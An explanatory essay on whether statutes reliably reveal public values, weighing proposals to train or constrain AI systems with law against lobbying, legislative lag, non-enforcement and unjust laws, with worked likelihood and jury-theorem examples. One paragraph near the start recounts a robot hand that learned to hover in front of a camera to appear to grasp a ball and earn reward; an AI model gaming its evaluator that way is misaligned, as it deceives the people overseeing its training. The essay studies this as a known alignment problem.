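# How well enacted law reflects what people value: lobbying, outdated statutes, unenforced laws and unjust laws

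## What it means to read law as evidence of values

Enacted law is the body of statutes and regulations that legislatures and agencies have formally adopted and that remain on the books. People mostly consult it to find out what they may and may not do, but some legal scholars and AI researchers also propose training AI systems on statutes, regulations and court decisions so that the systems can infer what people value. Law would then serve as a value signal, meaning observable evidence of what people value. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) sets out one such research programme and calls law both "an engine, and a camera", meaning that it steers conduct and also reflects the values behind it. Norm Ai (2025), a company that builds AI systems for legal and regulatory work, makes the same proposal and describes democratically endorsed law as "a knowledge base of societal values". How well law reflects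 values is largely a question for political science, because it depends on how legislatures make laws, how long the laws last and whether anyone enforces them.

### Why values are hard to write down

The proposal addresses a practical difficulty, which is that people don't write down in advance all the preferences an AI assistant needs to know. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) imagines a user who asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a day in May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race takes place there that day, and the best room left costs $1,000. Whether the assistant should book it depends on whether the user is going to the race and how much the user would pay to avoid a crowd of racing fans.

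Engineers who try to write values down tend to fail in ways they did not foresee. A common training method uses a reward function, a formula that scores what a system does in each situation, but no formula covers more than a small fraction of the situations a system will meet. Nay describes a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. Programmers can also write very different code for the same rule, even one that seems to need no interpretation. In another experiment that Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued.

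The difficulty grows with many people, because they want different things. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most current methods train AI systems to follow policies that companies write for themselves, or to satisfy individual users. Neither has much claim to represent a society. Law looks attractive by comparison because it already exists, it is long and detailed, and statutes, at least, were passed by a vote.

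### Learning from law and obeying it

Inferring people's values from a law is different from having to obey it, and much of the writing on AI and law concerns obedience. Kolt and colleagues use the term legal alignment for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three ways to do this: making systems comply with legal rules, borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation, and borrowing legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. A developer could do all three while believing that many laws are poor guides to what anyone wants.

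In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the person they act for but refuse to break the law on that person's behalf. They distinguish this from intent-alignment, where the agent does whatever its principal intends, and from value-alignment, where the agent also observes ethical limits, usually chosen by its developer. They prefer law to the developer's ethics because developers are a narrow slice of humanity, whereas law in a republic, they argue, is more legitimate than any other single repository of values. That argument can hold even where a law doesn't match public opinion. For example, a driver may have good reason to respect a speed limit that most of the town considers too low.

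Boeglin comes closer to using law as evidence of values, arguing that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises AI systems for bad conduct and neglected that it could also be a coach that teaches them how to behave. But the two roles need separate defences. Boeglin answers the objection that law is flawed by saying that we should reform it for everyone, since it is unclear why AI systems should play by different rules from the rest of us. This is a fair defence of obeying flawed law, but it doesn't justify treating that law as evidence of what people value. If a producers' association obtains a tariff on sugar, an AI system that takes the tariff as proof that the public wants more expensive sugar has formed a false belief, even if it obeys the law and pays the duty.

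A law that nobody objects to can also bind people without showing what they value. Nay notes that some legislation, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, helps people coordinate and carries no value signal of its own. An AI driver should follow that rule strictly but infer nothing from it about which side people prefer. A repealed statute no longer binds anyone, but it may still be good evidence of what voters valued at the time.

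### What "law tracks values" can mean

The claim that law reflects people's values is ambiguous in at least three ways, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

Reading law as evidence of values leaves open whose values it reflects. Nay cites Seth Baum's list of the choices that anyone combining people's views must make: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what the views are) and aggregation (how to merge them into one). Every lawmaking system depends on some answer to each, usually unstated. In a town of 1,000 adults, suppose 600 mildly enjoy late-night fireworks and 400 cannot sleep through them. A ban would go against the majority, but it may still fit the town's values if strength of feeling counts. If the fireworks also terrify children, who cannot vote, then counting only voters leaves out some of the people affected. Similarly, when a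 well-organised minority gets its way by lobbying, the result looks like a distortion on a majority standard but may look like a success on a standard that weighs intensity.

Another question is which values a law reflects. A law records a policy preference, which rests on both deeper moral commitments and beliefs about facts. Nay points out that when legislators ban phone use while driving, they may reveal a belief that it is dangerous. Two towns that care equally about human life could pass different laws because they disagree about what causes crashes. Fixed thresholds mislead in a similar way. Few people think that anything changes morally at midnight on an eighteenth birthday. Boeglin, using a distinction from the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, suggests that such a cut-off may be a decision rule for courts, and that the conduct rule addressed to the public is vaguer and broader.

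The type of law also affects what a reader can learn. Criminal and administrative law mostly show what people will not tolerate. Spending and entitlement laws are better evidence of what they want more of. Boeglin suggests that an AI system might conclude from such laws that a society values childhood education above adult education, though a budget also reflects what things cost. Boeglin concedes that law gives much clearer guidance on prohibitions than on positive aims. Kolt and colleagues go further, arguing that law encodes only a small subset of a community's values and that no law addresses many consequential questions.

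The last ambiguity is which law to read. Suppose a statute limits speed on a highway to 65 miles per hour, an agency regulation lowers the limit near schools, a court has excused a driver who was rushing a patient to hospital, and the police stop nobody below 75. Someone who wants to know how the public weighs speed against safety will get a different answer from each. Nay regards statutes as the better source for what people value and court decisions as better for how to apply those values. Enforcement complicates both, because the text alone makes people look stricter than they are. Kolt and colleagues observe that legislators wrote most laws expecting partial enforcement, so a car that obeyed every traffic law perfectly might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers implicitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency.

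### Random error and bias

Any record of values contains both random error and systematic bias. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out as the record grows. For example, one bill fails because its sponsor falls ill, and another passes because a scandal broke that week. Systematic bias remains however large the record gets because it skews results the same way every time, as when landlords have a permanent lobby and tenants have none.

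Reading more laws reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 60% of a population wants stronger protection for tenants, and an observer estimates this figure from housing laws alone. Each law gives an estimate with a random error of typically 20 points and a bias of 15 points towards landlords. If the random errors are independent, averaging *n* laws shrinks them to 20/√*n* points: 10 points with four laws, 2 with a hundred, and 0.2 with ten thousand. The bias stays at 15 points, so the typical total error is √(15² + 20²/*n*), which falls from 18 points with four laws to 15.1 with a hundred and barely falls after that. The average settles at 45%, and an observer who has read ten thousand laws will be very confident in the false conclusion that only a minority wants the protection.

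AI systems can read all the law there is, and Boeglin counts the quantity of statutes, regulations and cases among the reasons why law suits machine learning. That seems right for learning what the rules are. But when a system uses law to learn what people value, reading more of it averages out random mismatches between law and values without removing systematic bias. Reducing that bias takes information from outside the legal text, such as a survey or a record of who lobbied for what.

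### How far one law should move a belief

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly an observation counts as evidence. For a law, it is the probability that the law would exist if people hold a given value, divided by the probability that it would exist if they do not. Multiplying the initial odds that people hold the value by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the law is not evidence either way.

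Suppose a state forbids landlords to shut off a tenant's heating in winter over unpaid rent, and an observer wants to know whether most adults there believe that nobody should go cold because of a debt. With no other information, the observer starts at even odds, or 50%. If the legislature would pass such a law 60% of the time when most people hold that belief and 20% of the time when they do not, the ratio of the two probabilities is 3. The odds therefore become three to one, and the observer's confidence rises to 75%. The table shows how confident the same observer would be under other assumptions.

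| What the observer sees | Chance if most people hold the value | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law exists; legislators loosely follow opinion | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| The law exists; heating-fuel suppliers lobbied for it | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| The law exists; suppliers get their way whatever voters think | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
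| No such law exists; legislators loosely follow opinion | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |

Lobbying makes a law more likely whether or not people support it, which makes the law worse evidence of what they value. It can even make a law more likely where people oppose it than where they support it. For example, a state is probably more likely to stop towns from banning plastic bags if many townspeople want a ban, because otherwise the manufacturers would have little reason to ask for the statute. Someone reading the statute naively would take it as a sign that people like plastic bags.

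Legislative procedure also affects the ratio. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a US Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Neil Gorsuch says the framers of the Constitution divided the legislature so that any new law would need something like a supermajority of the people's representatives. Suppose such hurdles cut the chances in the heating example from 60% and 20% to 30% and 5%. The ratio for a law that passes doubles to 6, while the ratio for a missing law moves from 0.5 to about 0.74, so a missing law is weaker evidence than before. The same hurdles make old laws harder to read as evidence, because they protect a law from repeal after opinion has turned.

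Multiplying the ratios for several laws is valid only if each law is a separate piece of evidence. Three independent statutes with a ratio of 3 each give odds of 27 to 1. If one trade association drafted all three and legislators passed them as a package, together they may be no stronger evidence than a single statute.

Political scientists who study how well governments follow the public distinguish congruence from responsiveness. Congruence is a match between a law and what the majority prefers at a given time. Responsiveness is how much a law's content, or the chance of having the law, changes when opinion changes. High congruence does not prove that law is good evidence of values. If most people hold the heating value in 90 of 100 states, and the suppliers obtain their law in 80% of states whether or not the majority holds that value, law and majority opinion will agree in 74 states (72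 with both the value and the law, and 2 with neither). Yet responsiveness is zero and the likelihood ratio is 1. Laws are also sometimes responsive without being congruent, as when legislators strengthen protection whenever support for it rises but always stop well short of what the majority wants. An observer could learn from these laws which way opinion was moving, but not how much protection the majority wanted.

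### The main distortions

Lobbying shifts law towards the interests of groups that can organise and pay. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Legislative lag is the time between a change in what people value and the matching change in law, during which the law reflects the views of an earlier public. When officials stop enforcing a law that has not been repealed, it becomes a dead letter. Some laws are unjust to people whom the lawmakers excluded or ignored.

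Injustice is a different kind of problem from lobbying, capture, lag and non-enforcement, which all weaken the connection between a law and what the public now wants. An unjust law may reflect those wants very closely. A statute that kept a minority out of the public schools, for example, may have been just what most voters of the time asked for. It would then be fully congruent, its likelihood ratio could be high, and an observer would be right to infer that the majority wanted segregation. But the excluded children and their parents had no standing when the legislature gauged public opinion. Removing the influence of lobbyists would not fix this, and neither would a newer statute if the same people still had no say.

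Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned AI system must not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. This settles whether to obey the most clearly unjust laws, but the system must still decide what to believe about the people who passed them, and whether a value those people sincerely held should influence its actions at all.

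## The view that law is the best available record of shared values

People who recommend law as a guide to values generally accept that it is flawed. They argue that AI systems have to learn a society's values from some source, and that the other sources are worse. Nay, who founded Norm Ai, has made the fullest case for this view.

### Nay's case for public law

The argument starts from the problem that an AI system that serves its user faithfully can harm everyone else. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get rid of a shed full of old paint as cheaply as possible. The cheapest way is to pour it down the drain, and nothing in the arrangement between the user and the assistant protects the people downstream. Nay wants public law to protect them. Public law covers people's duties to society and the powers of the state, as opposed to private agreements such as contracts. *Aligning AI Agents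 with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay's 2025 restatement of the case, treats public law as a constantly updated store of what a society has decided AI systems should not do. Some statutes also declare values directly. Nay quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the Endangered Species Act, which has become a symbol of a particular view of how people should treat nature.

Nay spends more effort rejecting moral philosophy than any other alternative to law. A developer could build an ethical theory such as utilitarianism into an AI system, but philosophers disagree about which theory is right, none of the theories is precise enough to program, and no institution can rule on disputed cases. Even if developers settled on one theory, the people affected would have no reason to accept it and no procedure for revising it as moral views changed. Getting their consent would require something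 like a council on AI ethics whose rulings everybody respected, which Nay considers wholly impractical. Legislatures and courts already merge conflicting views into rules that most people accept even when they lose the vote. Nay adds that companies have a commercial motive to build AI that understands the law, because they want to avoid liability, while a company that made its system as moral as possible might lose out to less scrupulous competitors.

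Much of the case for this view supports law's authority more than its accuracy as a record of shared values. Suppose 40% of a city's adults vote in a referendum on closing the centre to cars, and 51% of them vote yes. The result is legitimate and drivers should obey it, but only about one adult in five voted for the closure.

Nay calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the norms and values of the governed", a ranking that critics dispute. Nay doesn't claim that legislatures measure opinion perfectly. Law reflects the "path-dependent structure of political power", so whoever held power when lawmakers first settled a question may still influence the rules today.

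### The condition that law is "properly parsed"

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay argues that law, "if properly parsed", offers the most legitimate picture of societal values that a computer can obtain.

Parsing in this sense includes working out both what a statute requires and how much it reveals about what people value now, which is its expressive power. Nay wants researchers to find ways of weighting each law by that power. Newer statutes might count for more because they reflect more recent public attitudes. Areas of law might count for less where historical injustice has kept them from catching up with present views. Nay also warns of political bias in the decisions of courts and agencies that are supposed to be independent, and accepts that AI systems will need another source of ethics where law is silent or prejudiced.

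The weights are hard to choose. A simple rule would halve a statute's weight every 20 years. This would discount an old homicide law that nearly everyone still supports, and give full weight to a tax exemption that a trade association obtained last month. A better rule would need information that the legal text doesn't contain about who supports each law and how it passed. Nay describes the weighting of laws as an open research area, so the conditional claim depends partly on methods that did not exist when Nay made it.

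### Johnston's stronger claim

*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston, 2023) goes further than Nay, who treats ethics as a supplement to law. Johnston regards the two as inseparable and argues for the "essential equivalence" of democratic law and consensus ethics. Johnston uses "consensus ethics" to mean moral rules that a large majority of the people affected have agreed on through discussion. This excludes purely individual values, which Johnston thinks often rest on emotion or confusion.

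On this account, a legal system has a core of moral values and a shell of statutes, regulations and cases that apply those values in detail. Drafters often state the core at the start of a founding document. The preamble to the US Constitution, for example, lists justice, domestic tranquillity and the general welfare among its aims. Where the core and shell conflict, Johnston wants the core to prevail, which would make loopholes harder to exploit. A tax shelter might comply with every line of the tax code but still violate a core principle that people should pay their fair share.

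Johnston is most persuasive on the difference between what people do and what they are willing to make law. An AI system that learned values by watching people would learn from their impulsive and inconsistent behaviour as well as their better moments. To make a law, people must state a rule in public, argue about it and accept that it will apply to them. Many drivers who speed past a school would still vote for the speed limit, and the limit is arguably the better record of what they value. Johnston therefore believes law can deliver what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

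The equivalence between law and moral consensus is harder to defend. Johnston writes that democratic law should reflect broad agreement if it is to be effective, but this is a standard for good law, not evidence that existing law meets it. Johnston also defines law very broadly, including professional codes of conduct, household rules and the laws of chess. Under that definition, a moral consensus becomes law as soon as a group writes it down and enforces it. The equivalence then holds almost by definition, so it is little help in judging whether a particular tariff matches what the public wants. Johnston does make one factual claim, that a powerful minority cannot game the law for selfish ends, but in the same paper Johnston lists corruption and susceptibility to gaming among the fair criticisms of legal systems.

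Johnston also writes that when law and public opinion conflict, legislators might amend the detailed rules, or the core values if the consensus has moved. But if bad actors or false information have misled the public, Johnston would keep the core values and try to win people back to them. A gap between law and opinion could therefore mean that the law is out of date or that the public is mistaken, and an observer who has only the law cannot tell which.

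### Boeglin on legitimacy and learnability

Boeglin makes the more modest claim that law is a more legitimate guide for AI systems than the alternatives and is easier for them to learn.

The argument from legitimacy is that people with different moral commitments fight in politics over which values should bind everyone, and law records the outcome. Boeglin admits that the American contest has democratic shortcomings, including a gerrymandered Congress (one with district boundaries drawn for partisan advantage), presidents who lost the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court. But Boeglin still thinks law has a stronger claim to legitimacy than utilitarianism, which nobody has voted into force, or the other possible sources of values for AI. Law also varies from place to place, so developers could tune a system to each jurisdiction instead of applying one country's values everywhere. Boeglin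 acknowledges the danger that a system tuned this way could absorb the racial, religious or sex discrimination that some countries embrace.

Boeglin compares how learnable law and ethics are under the main training methods. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with approved answers, and courts have produced many of these. In reinforcement learning, someone has to score the system's conduct, and lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is ethical. Boeglin cites figures showing that US appeal courts affirm over 90% of trial court decisions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a goal from observed behaviour. Ordinary people are poor subjects for learning ethics this way because they often act badly. Judges are better subjects for learning law, particularly if one accepts the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's definition of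 law as a prediction of what courts will do.

These advantages, like the quantity of law, help a system learn what is legal, not what people value. The 90% figure probably overstates even how much judges agree on the rules, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions.

Boeglin's answer to the charge that law is inconsistent faces a similar difficulty. Boeglin replies that inconsistency obscures a law's high-level purposes more than its application to particular cases, and cites Sunstein's point that lawmakers often agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason. This is reassuring for a system that only has to obey the law, but a system that has to infer values needs the high-level purposes. If a coalition of churches and trade unions persuaded a legislature to close shops on Sundays, the statute would not show whether its supporters valued worship or rest.

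Boeglin calls for flawed laws to be reformed for everyone and challenges critics to name something better for AI systems to follow. Boeglin thinks almost any substitute, such as the principles of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), would have serious problems of workability and legitimacy. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace law with a single alternative, but it is weaker when the task is to estimate what people value, because an observer can use several sources.

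### Why a statute might reveal public attitudes

Legitimacy and learnability do not show that statutes match what people think. For that, Nay relies on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, whose *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) offers an explanation of how law can change behaviour without the threat of punishment. People want the approval of others but are often unsure what others approve of, and a new law gives them a clue. Suppose a town council bans smoking in restaurants. A smoker who thought most diners didn't mind now has reason to think they do, and may stop smoking there even if no inspector ever visits. Scholars call this an expressive effect of law.

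The ban is a useful clue to public opinion because councillors have a strong reason to judge it correctly. McAdams later wrote in *The Expressive Powers of Law* that legislators "risk their jobs by defying public opinion or simply guessing wrong about it". They therefore study polls, and McAdams suggested treating legislation as a summary of those polls, weighted by the legislators' expert judgment of each poll's reliability. Nay quotes these passages and concludes that legislation largely reflects citizens' beliefs despite interest groups, and does so better than polls alone.

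The mechanism works through votes at the next election, so it gives more weight to people who would change their vote over an issue. Suppose a district has 10,000 voters, and 6,000 of them want landlords to register empty houses. Only 2% of these supporters (120 people) would change their vote over the issue, compared with 10% of the 4,000 opponents (400 people). A legislator who knows this and wants to keep the seat will vote against registration, although most of the district wants it. The legislator's vote partly reflects how strongly people feel, but an observer would be wrong to infer from it that most voters oppose registration.

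Legislators also have little incentive to judge public opinion correctly when few people are watching. A legislator who misjudges opinion on abortion may lose the seat, but one who misjudges opinion on how fast companies may write off machinery for tax runs almost no risk. McAdams's theory is therefore a good reason to infer people's values from prominent statutes, but a much weaker reason to infer them from technical provisions. It is weaker still for agency regulations, because the officials who write them usually aren't elected.

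### The jury theorem

In a talk described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams explained that a smoking ban conveys lawmakers' belief that smoke is harmful, as well as disapproval. *Is there an “informative” function of law?* (2018), which presents an online experiment, calls a law's effect informative when the law changes people's beliefs about the world in this way.

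Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, explained how citizens could rationally learn facts from legislators who know no more than they do. Their explanation uses a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right and judges independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls such results the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend voting as a way of reaching correct decisions.

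The same arithmetic applies if legislators are judging whether most of the public supports a ban. If 101 legislators judge independently, and each is right about public attitudes with probability 0.55, the probability that a majority of them is right is about 84%. This is the sum of C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*) for every *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* legislators out of 101. On average 55.55 legislators are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a wrong majority requires a result about one standard deviation below the average.

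If 101 legislators each vote as they think the public wants, and each is independently right 55% of the time whichever side the public takes, a law has an 84% chance of passing when the public supports it and a 16% chance when the public opposes it. Passage is therefore a little over five times as likely with public support as without it, which makes even a single statute strong evidence of what the public wants. With 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But voting also amplifies a shared tendency to misjudge the public. If each of the 101 legislators is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

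Even if each legislator is right 55% of the time on average, the majority may be right less often than any one of them. Edelman, in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, accepts the mathematics but shows that its legal meaning depends on the probability model behind the phrase "more likely than not to vote correctly". Suppose that every legislator is right 80% of the time on familiar issues and 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and that half of all issues are familiar. Each legislator is right 55% of the time overall. But the majority will almost always be right on familiar issues and wrong on unfamiliar ones, so it will be right only about half the time.

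### When legislators vote together

The theorem assumes independent judgements, but legislators often vote with their party. *Hawthorne Jury Theorems* applies the result to legislators choosing policies for the public good, and one of its conditions is that they vote on their own best judgement rather than with a bloc or faction.

Suppose that 20 of the 101 legislators follow their party leader, who is right about public attitudes 55% of the time, like everyone else. When the leader is wrong, all 20 vote the wrong way, and a correct majority requires 51 of the other 81 legislators to be right, which happens only about 9% of the time. The overall chance of a correct majority falls from 84% to 59%, even though nobody has become worse at judging opinion.

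A lobby can do more damage than a fallible leader because it wants the same law whatever the public thinks. The table compares the two cases. With a lobby, the bloc always votes for the law, while the other legislators still judge independently.

| Legislators in the bloc | Correct majority, bloc follows party leader | Lobby's law passes, public in favour | Lobby's law passes, public against | Likelihood ratio of lobby's law |
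|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 16% | about 5 |
| 10 | 75% | 98% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 59% | over 99% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 55% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.0 |

Ten votes out of 101 are enough to pass the law more often than not even when the public opposes it. With 30, its passage is no evidence of public support. But if the law fails despite the ten votes, the public very probably opposes it, because it fails about 2% of the time when the public is in favour and 46% of the time when the public is against it.

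Legislators can lose their independence even without pressure from party leaders or lobbyists. If legislation summarises the polls they consult, as McAdams suggested, a hundred legislators who trust the same misleading poll will make the same mistake. List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, add that people who understand the theorem may stop satisfying its assumptions. A legislator who knows that majorities tend to be right has a reason to copy colleagues instead of studying the evidence. If many do this, the result rests on a few independent opinions.

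Court-made doctrine has a similar weakness. According to *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, the theorem has little role where judges deliberate together and expect their rulings to bind later courts, and it suits lower-level decisions better. If an AI system finds the same principle in 50 appellate opinions, 49 of them may be applying the first court's judgement.

In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams claim that legislatures pool information well "in certain circumstances". They start with the simplest model, in which legislators vote sincerely, then consider lobbying, legislative institutions, strategic voting and legislators who care about the position their vote puts them in.

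### What capture and lag do to the model

Regulatory capture violates the assumption that votes express a judgement about what the public wants. A legislator who weakens a safety rule in return for an industry's campaign money may know that voters want the rule kept, so the vote is not evidence of their attitudes. An industry may also persuade a committee chair never to schedule a bill, so legislators never vote on it. When one captured official writes a regulation, there are no independent judgements to combine.

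Legislative lag breaks a different assumption, that public opinion is still what it was when legislators judged it. Suppose a statute had an 84% chance of matching public opinion when it passed, and there is a 20% chance that opinion has since moved to the other side. The statute now matches opinion with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2, or about 70%. If the chance of a reversal is 50%, the probability of a match is also 50%, and the statute is no evidence of current opinion. Nay expects an AI system that learns from law to stay in step with changing values automatically, but this works only for laws that legislators revisit. Fear of losing their seats may not make them do so, since voters can easily overlook a repeal that nobody proposed. A statute with an expiry date is better evidence in this respect, because each renewal requires a new vote by legislators who answer to current voters.

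## The view that law has no special standing as evidence

Nay and Boeglin want developers to consult law before other records of what people value. Two other groups of writers don't give law this priority as evidence. The first also wants AI systems to learn people's values, but regards law as a biased source to read alongside novels, surveys and everyday behaviour. The second wants AI systems to obey the law even where it matches nobody's values very well.

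### One biased source among many

Some of Nay's critics accept that law contains useful evidence about what people value and how they live together, but deny that law is special, because fiction and direct observation contain such evidence too. In their view, a capable AI system could weigh all of these sources for itself and would not need a legislature's summary.

Even if law is imperfect but better than any alternative, as Nay argues, that isn't a reason to use law alone. Suppose estimates of public opinion based on law are typically wrong by 15 points and those based on popular novels by 30, and the two errors are unrelated. The best combination gives law four-fifths of the weight and novels one-fifth, and its typical error is about 13.4 points, so adding a source with twice the error of law still improves the estimate. Combining four sources as good as law, with unrelated biases, would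 reduce the typical error to 7.5 points, which no number of additional statutes could do.

The improvement is smaller if the sources share a bias. For example, the people who can afford lobbyists may also own the newspapers and choose which books to publish. If the biases of any two sources have a correlation of 0.5, using four sources reduces the typical error only to about 12 points. The critics' case therefore depends partly on whether other sources are biased in different directions from law.

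Nay also values law because it has already merged many people's views into one authoritative text. This helps settle disputes, but merging loses information. A smoking ban that passed by 51 votes to 50 reads the same in the statute book as one that passed by 95 to 6.

The critics' main objection to law in particular is that unjust power distorts it, for instance by denying some people the vote. Nay replies that courts constantly test laws. But courts belong to the same legal system, and they mostly test what a law means and whether it is valid. If a state lets only property owners vote and its legislature makes eviction easier, rulings that apply the statute will clarify when a landlord may evict, but no number of them will show whether tenants think evictions should be easy. Nay's critics add that the case for law often describes an ideal democracy, whereas developers can train AI systems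 only on existing law.

Law also leaves out much of what people care about. Liberal democracies mostly use it to set limits within which people pursue their own values. It is usually legal to lie to a friend or make a child cry, and few statutes require anyone to visit a dying parent. An AI system that assumed people don't care about what the law leaves out would badly misunderstand them. Nay agrees that a system helping one person needs ethics as well as law, but thinks only law can settle disputes between people whose ethics conflict.

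A more sympathetic critic sees law as good training data but not as a ready-made statement of values. Court decisions contain many worked examples of what vague standards such as "reasonable care" mean in practice. People can interpret these standards because they share much background knowledge with the drafters. An AI system without that knowledge might follow the words but miss their purpose. On this view, developers should use law to test whether a system understands that purpose. They could withhold from training all the rulings on one topic, or all those after a certain date, and see how well the system predicts them.

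Predicting legal rulings would be a useful test of legal understanding, but a weaker test of whether a system knows what people value. For example, a system could predict every ruling on a sugar tariff without learning whether the public wants the tariff.

### Whether a statute has a purpose to reveal

People can learn the spirit of a law only if it has one. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and so legislatures don't have intentions in the way that people do. Part of the argument comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. Even if every legislator ranks the options consistently, majority voting may not produce a consistent ranking.

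In a hypothetical legislature, 99 members in three equal blocs are deciding whether to stop landlords from cutting off the heating of tenants who owe rent. They could protect all tenants, protect only families with children, or do nothing.

| Bloc (33 legislators each) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' advocates | All tenants | Families only | Nothing |
| Moderates worried about cost | Families only | Nothing | All tenants |
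| Opponents of special treatment | Nothing | All tenants | Families only |

Protecting all tenants beats protecting families only, by 66 votes to 33. Protecting families only beats doing nothing by the same margin, and doing nothing beats protecting all tenants. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back until last always wins. The chair can therefore produce any of the three outcomes without anyone changing their mind. The resulting statute may reflect only the order of the votes rather than the legislature's considered preference.

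These cycles need a particular pattern of disagreement. If the third bloc preferred protecting families to protecting everyone, the families-only law would beat both alternatives and the order would not matter. Legislators who disagree mainly about how much protection to give will usually have preferences that produce a clear winner like this, so cycles are probably less common than the example suggests. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* also asks why it should matter that several policies could each win a majority, since no minority is imposing its will. That is a reasonable defence of the result's legitimacy, but it doesn't help anyone infer preferences from whichever policy won.

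There is reason to doubt legislative intent even without cycles. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) points out that schools of legal interpretation that otherwise disagree share the premise that a large, complex legislature has no actual intention about the difficult questions that typically reach court. For example, a statute banning vehicles from a park plainly covers lorries, but its supporters may never have thought about electric wheelchairs, and those who did may have disagreed. The doubt is therefore strongest in the unforeseen cases where an AI system would most need to know the law's purpose. *The Dignity of Legislation* (Waldron, 1995) suggests that law made by an assembly of hundreds may need a different theory from the edicts of a single rational lawgiver.

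A statute can still be evidence of values even if it has no single purpose, just as a path worn across a lawn shows where people walk even though nobody intended to make it. A heating law may be more likely to pass where voters care about tenants, even if its supporters had mixed motives. However, the statute may show that people wanted tenants protected without showing why, or how far they wanted the protection to extend.

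*Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* distinguishes intentions that helped cause a statute from an intention that an interpreter supplies afterwards to make sense of it. Only the first kind is direct evidence of what the lawmakers wanted. A judge may have good reasons to treat a confused compromise as if it had one sensible aim, but an AI system that learns this aim from the ruling is learning partly what the judge considers sensible.

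### Following the law without learning values from it

O'Keefe and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by using law only to limit how an AI may act. Their law-following AI learns what to do from the person it serves. They are especially concerned about governments' use of AI agents. Human officials may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent built only to carry out its principal's wishes would have neither reason to refuse. Legal immunity also often protects officials and the state from being sued afterwards. An AI agent that refuses to help with extortion or an unlawful arrest prevents the harm even if it has learned nothing about public values from the criminal code.

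O'Keefe and colleagues compare legal limits on AI with limits chosen by developers. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had adjusted to produce more diverse pictures, depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused some requests for pictures of white couples. Many people concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues think legal limits would be easier to defend, because people broadly agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what the rules mean. Within those limits, different users could have AI agents with very different values.

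They still rely partly on the idea that law tracks values. To defend law's legitimacy, they quote Justice Gorsuch's description of new laws as the product of "widespread social consensus" and cite Nay's claim that law is the most democratic record of people's values. If many laws lack such a consensus, that part of the defence is weaker. The arguments about restraining governments and having a clear way to settle disputes would be unaffected.

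Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", meaning that complying with law is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. This fits their view that law covers only a small part of a community's values. A lower bound can leave values out and still be sound, as long as safe and ethical AI really must meet every requirement in it. Some laws fail that condition. If tractor manufacturers persuaded a legislature to forbid farmers from bypassing the software locks on their own tractors, an AI system that refused to help with a repair would be enforcing the manufacturers' interests. Kolt and colleagues accept that strict compliance can be unjust and that breaking a law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience.

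A developer could reduce this problem by choosing which laws the system must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law in high-stakes settings, and laws against murder and fraud are much less likely than a tariff to result from lobbying. But someone has to decide which laws are core, and the more laws a developer excludes as unfair, the more the system again depends on the developer's own values.

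Interpretation raises a similar difficulty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that an AI system following the spirit of the law must work out the moral purpose behind each rule, which in practice means aligning the system with values after all. If Shepsle is right, some statutes have no such purpose, and the system would have to supply one. Following only the letter of the law avoids this problem but lets the system exploit loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that courts settle disagreements about the law, whereas ethics has no equivalent. However, an AI agent often has to act before a court has ruled.

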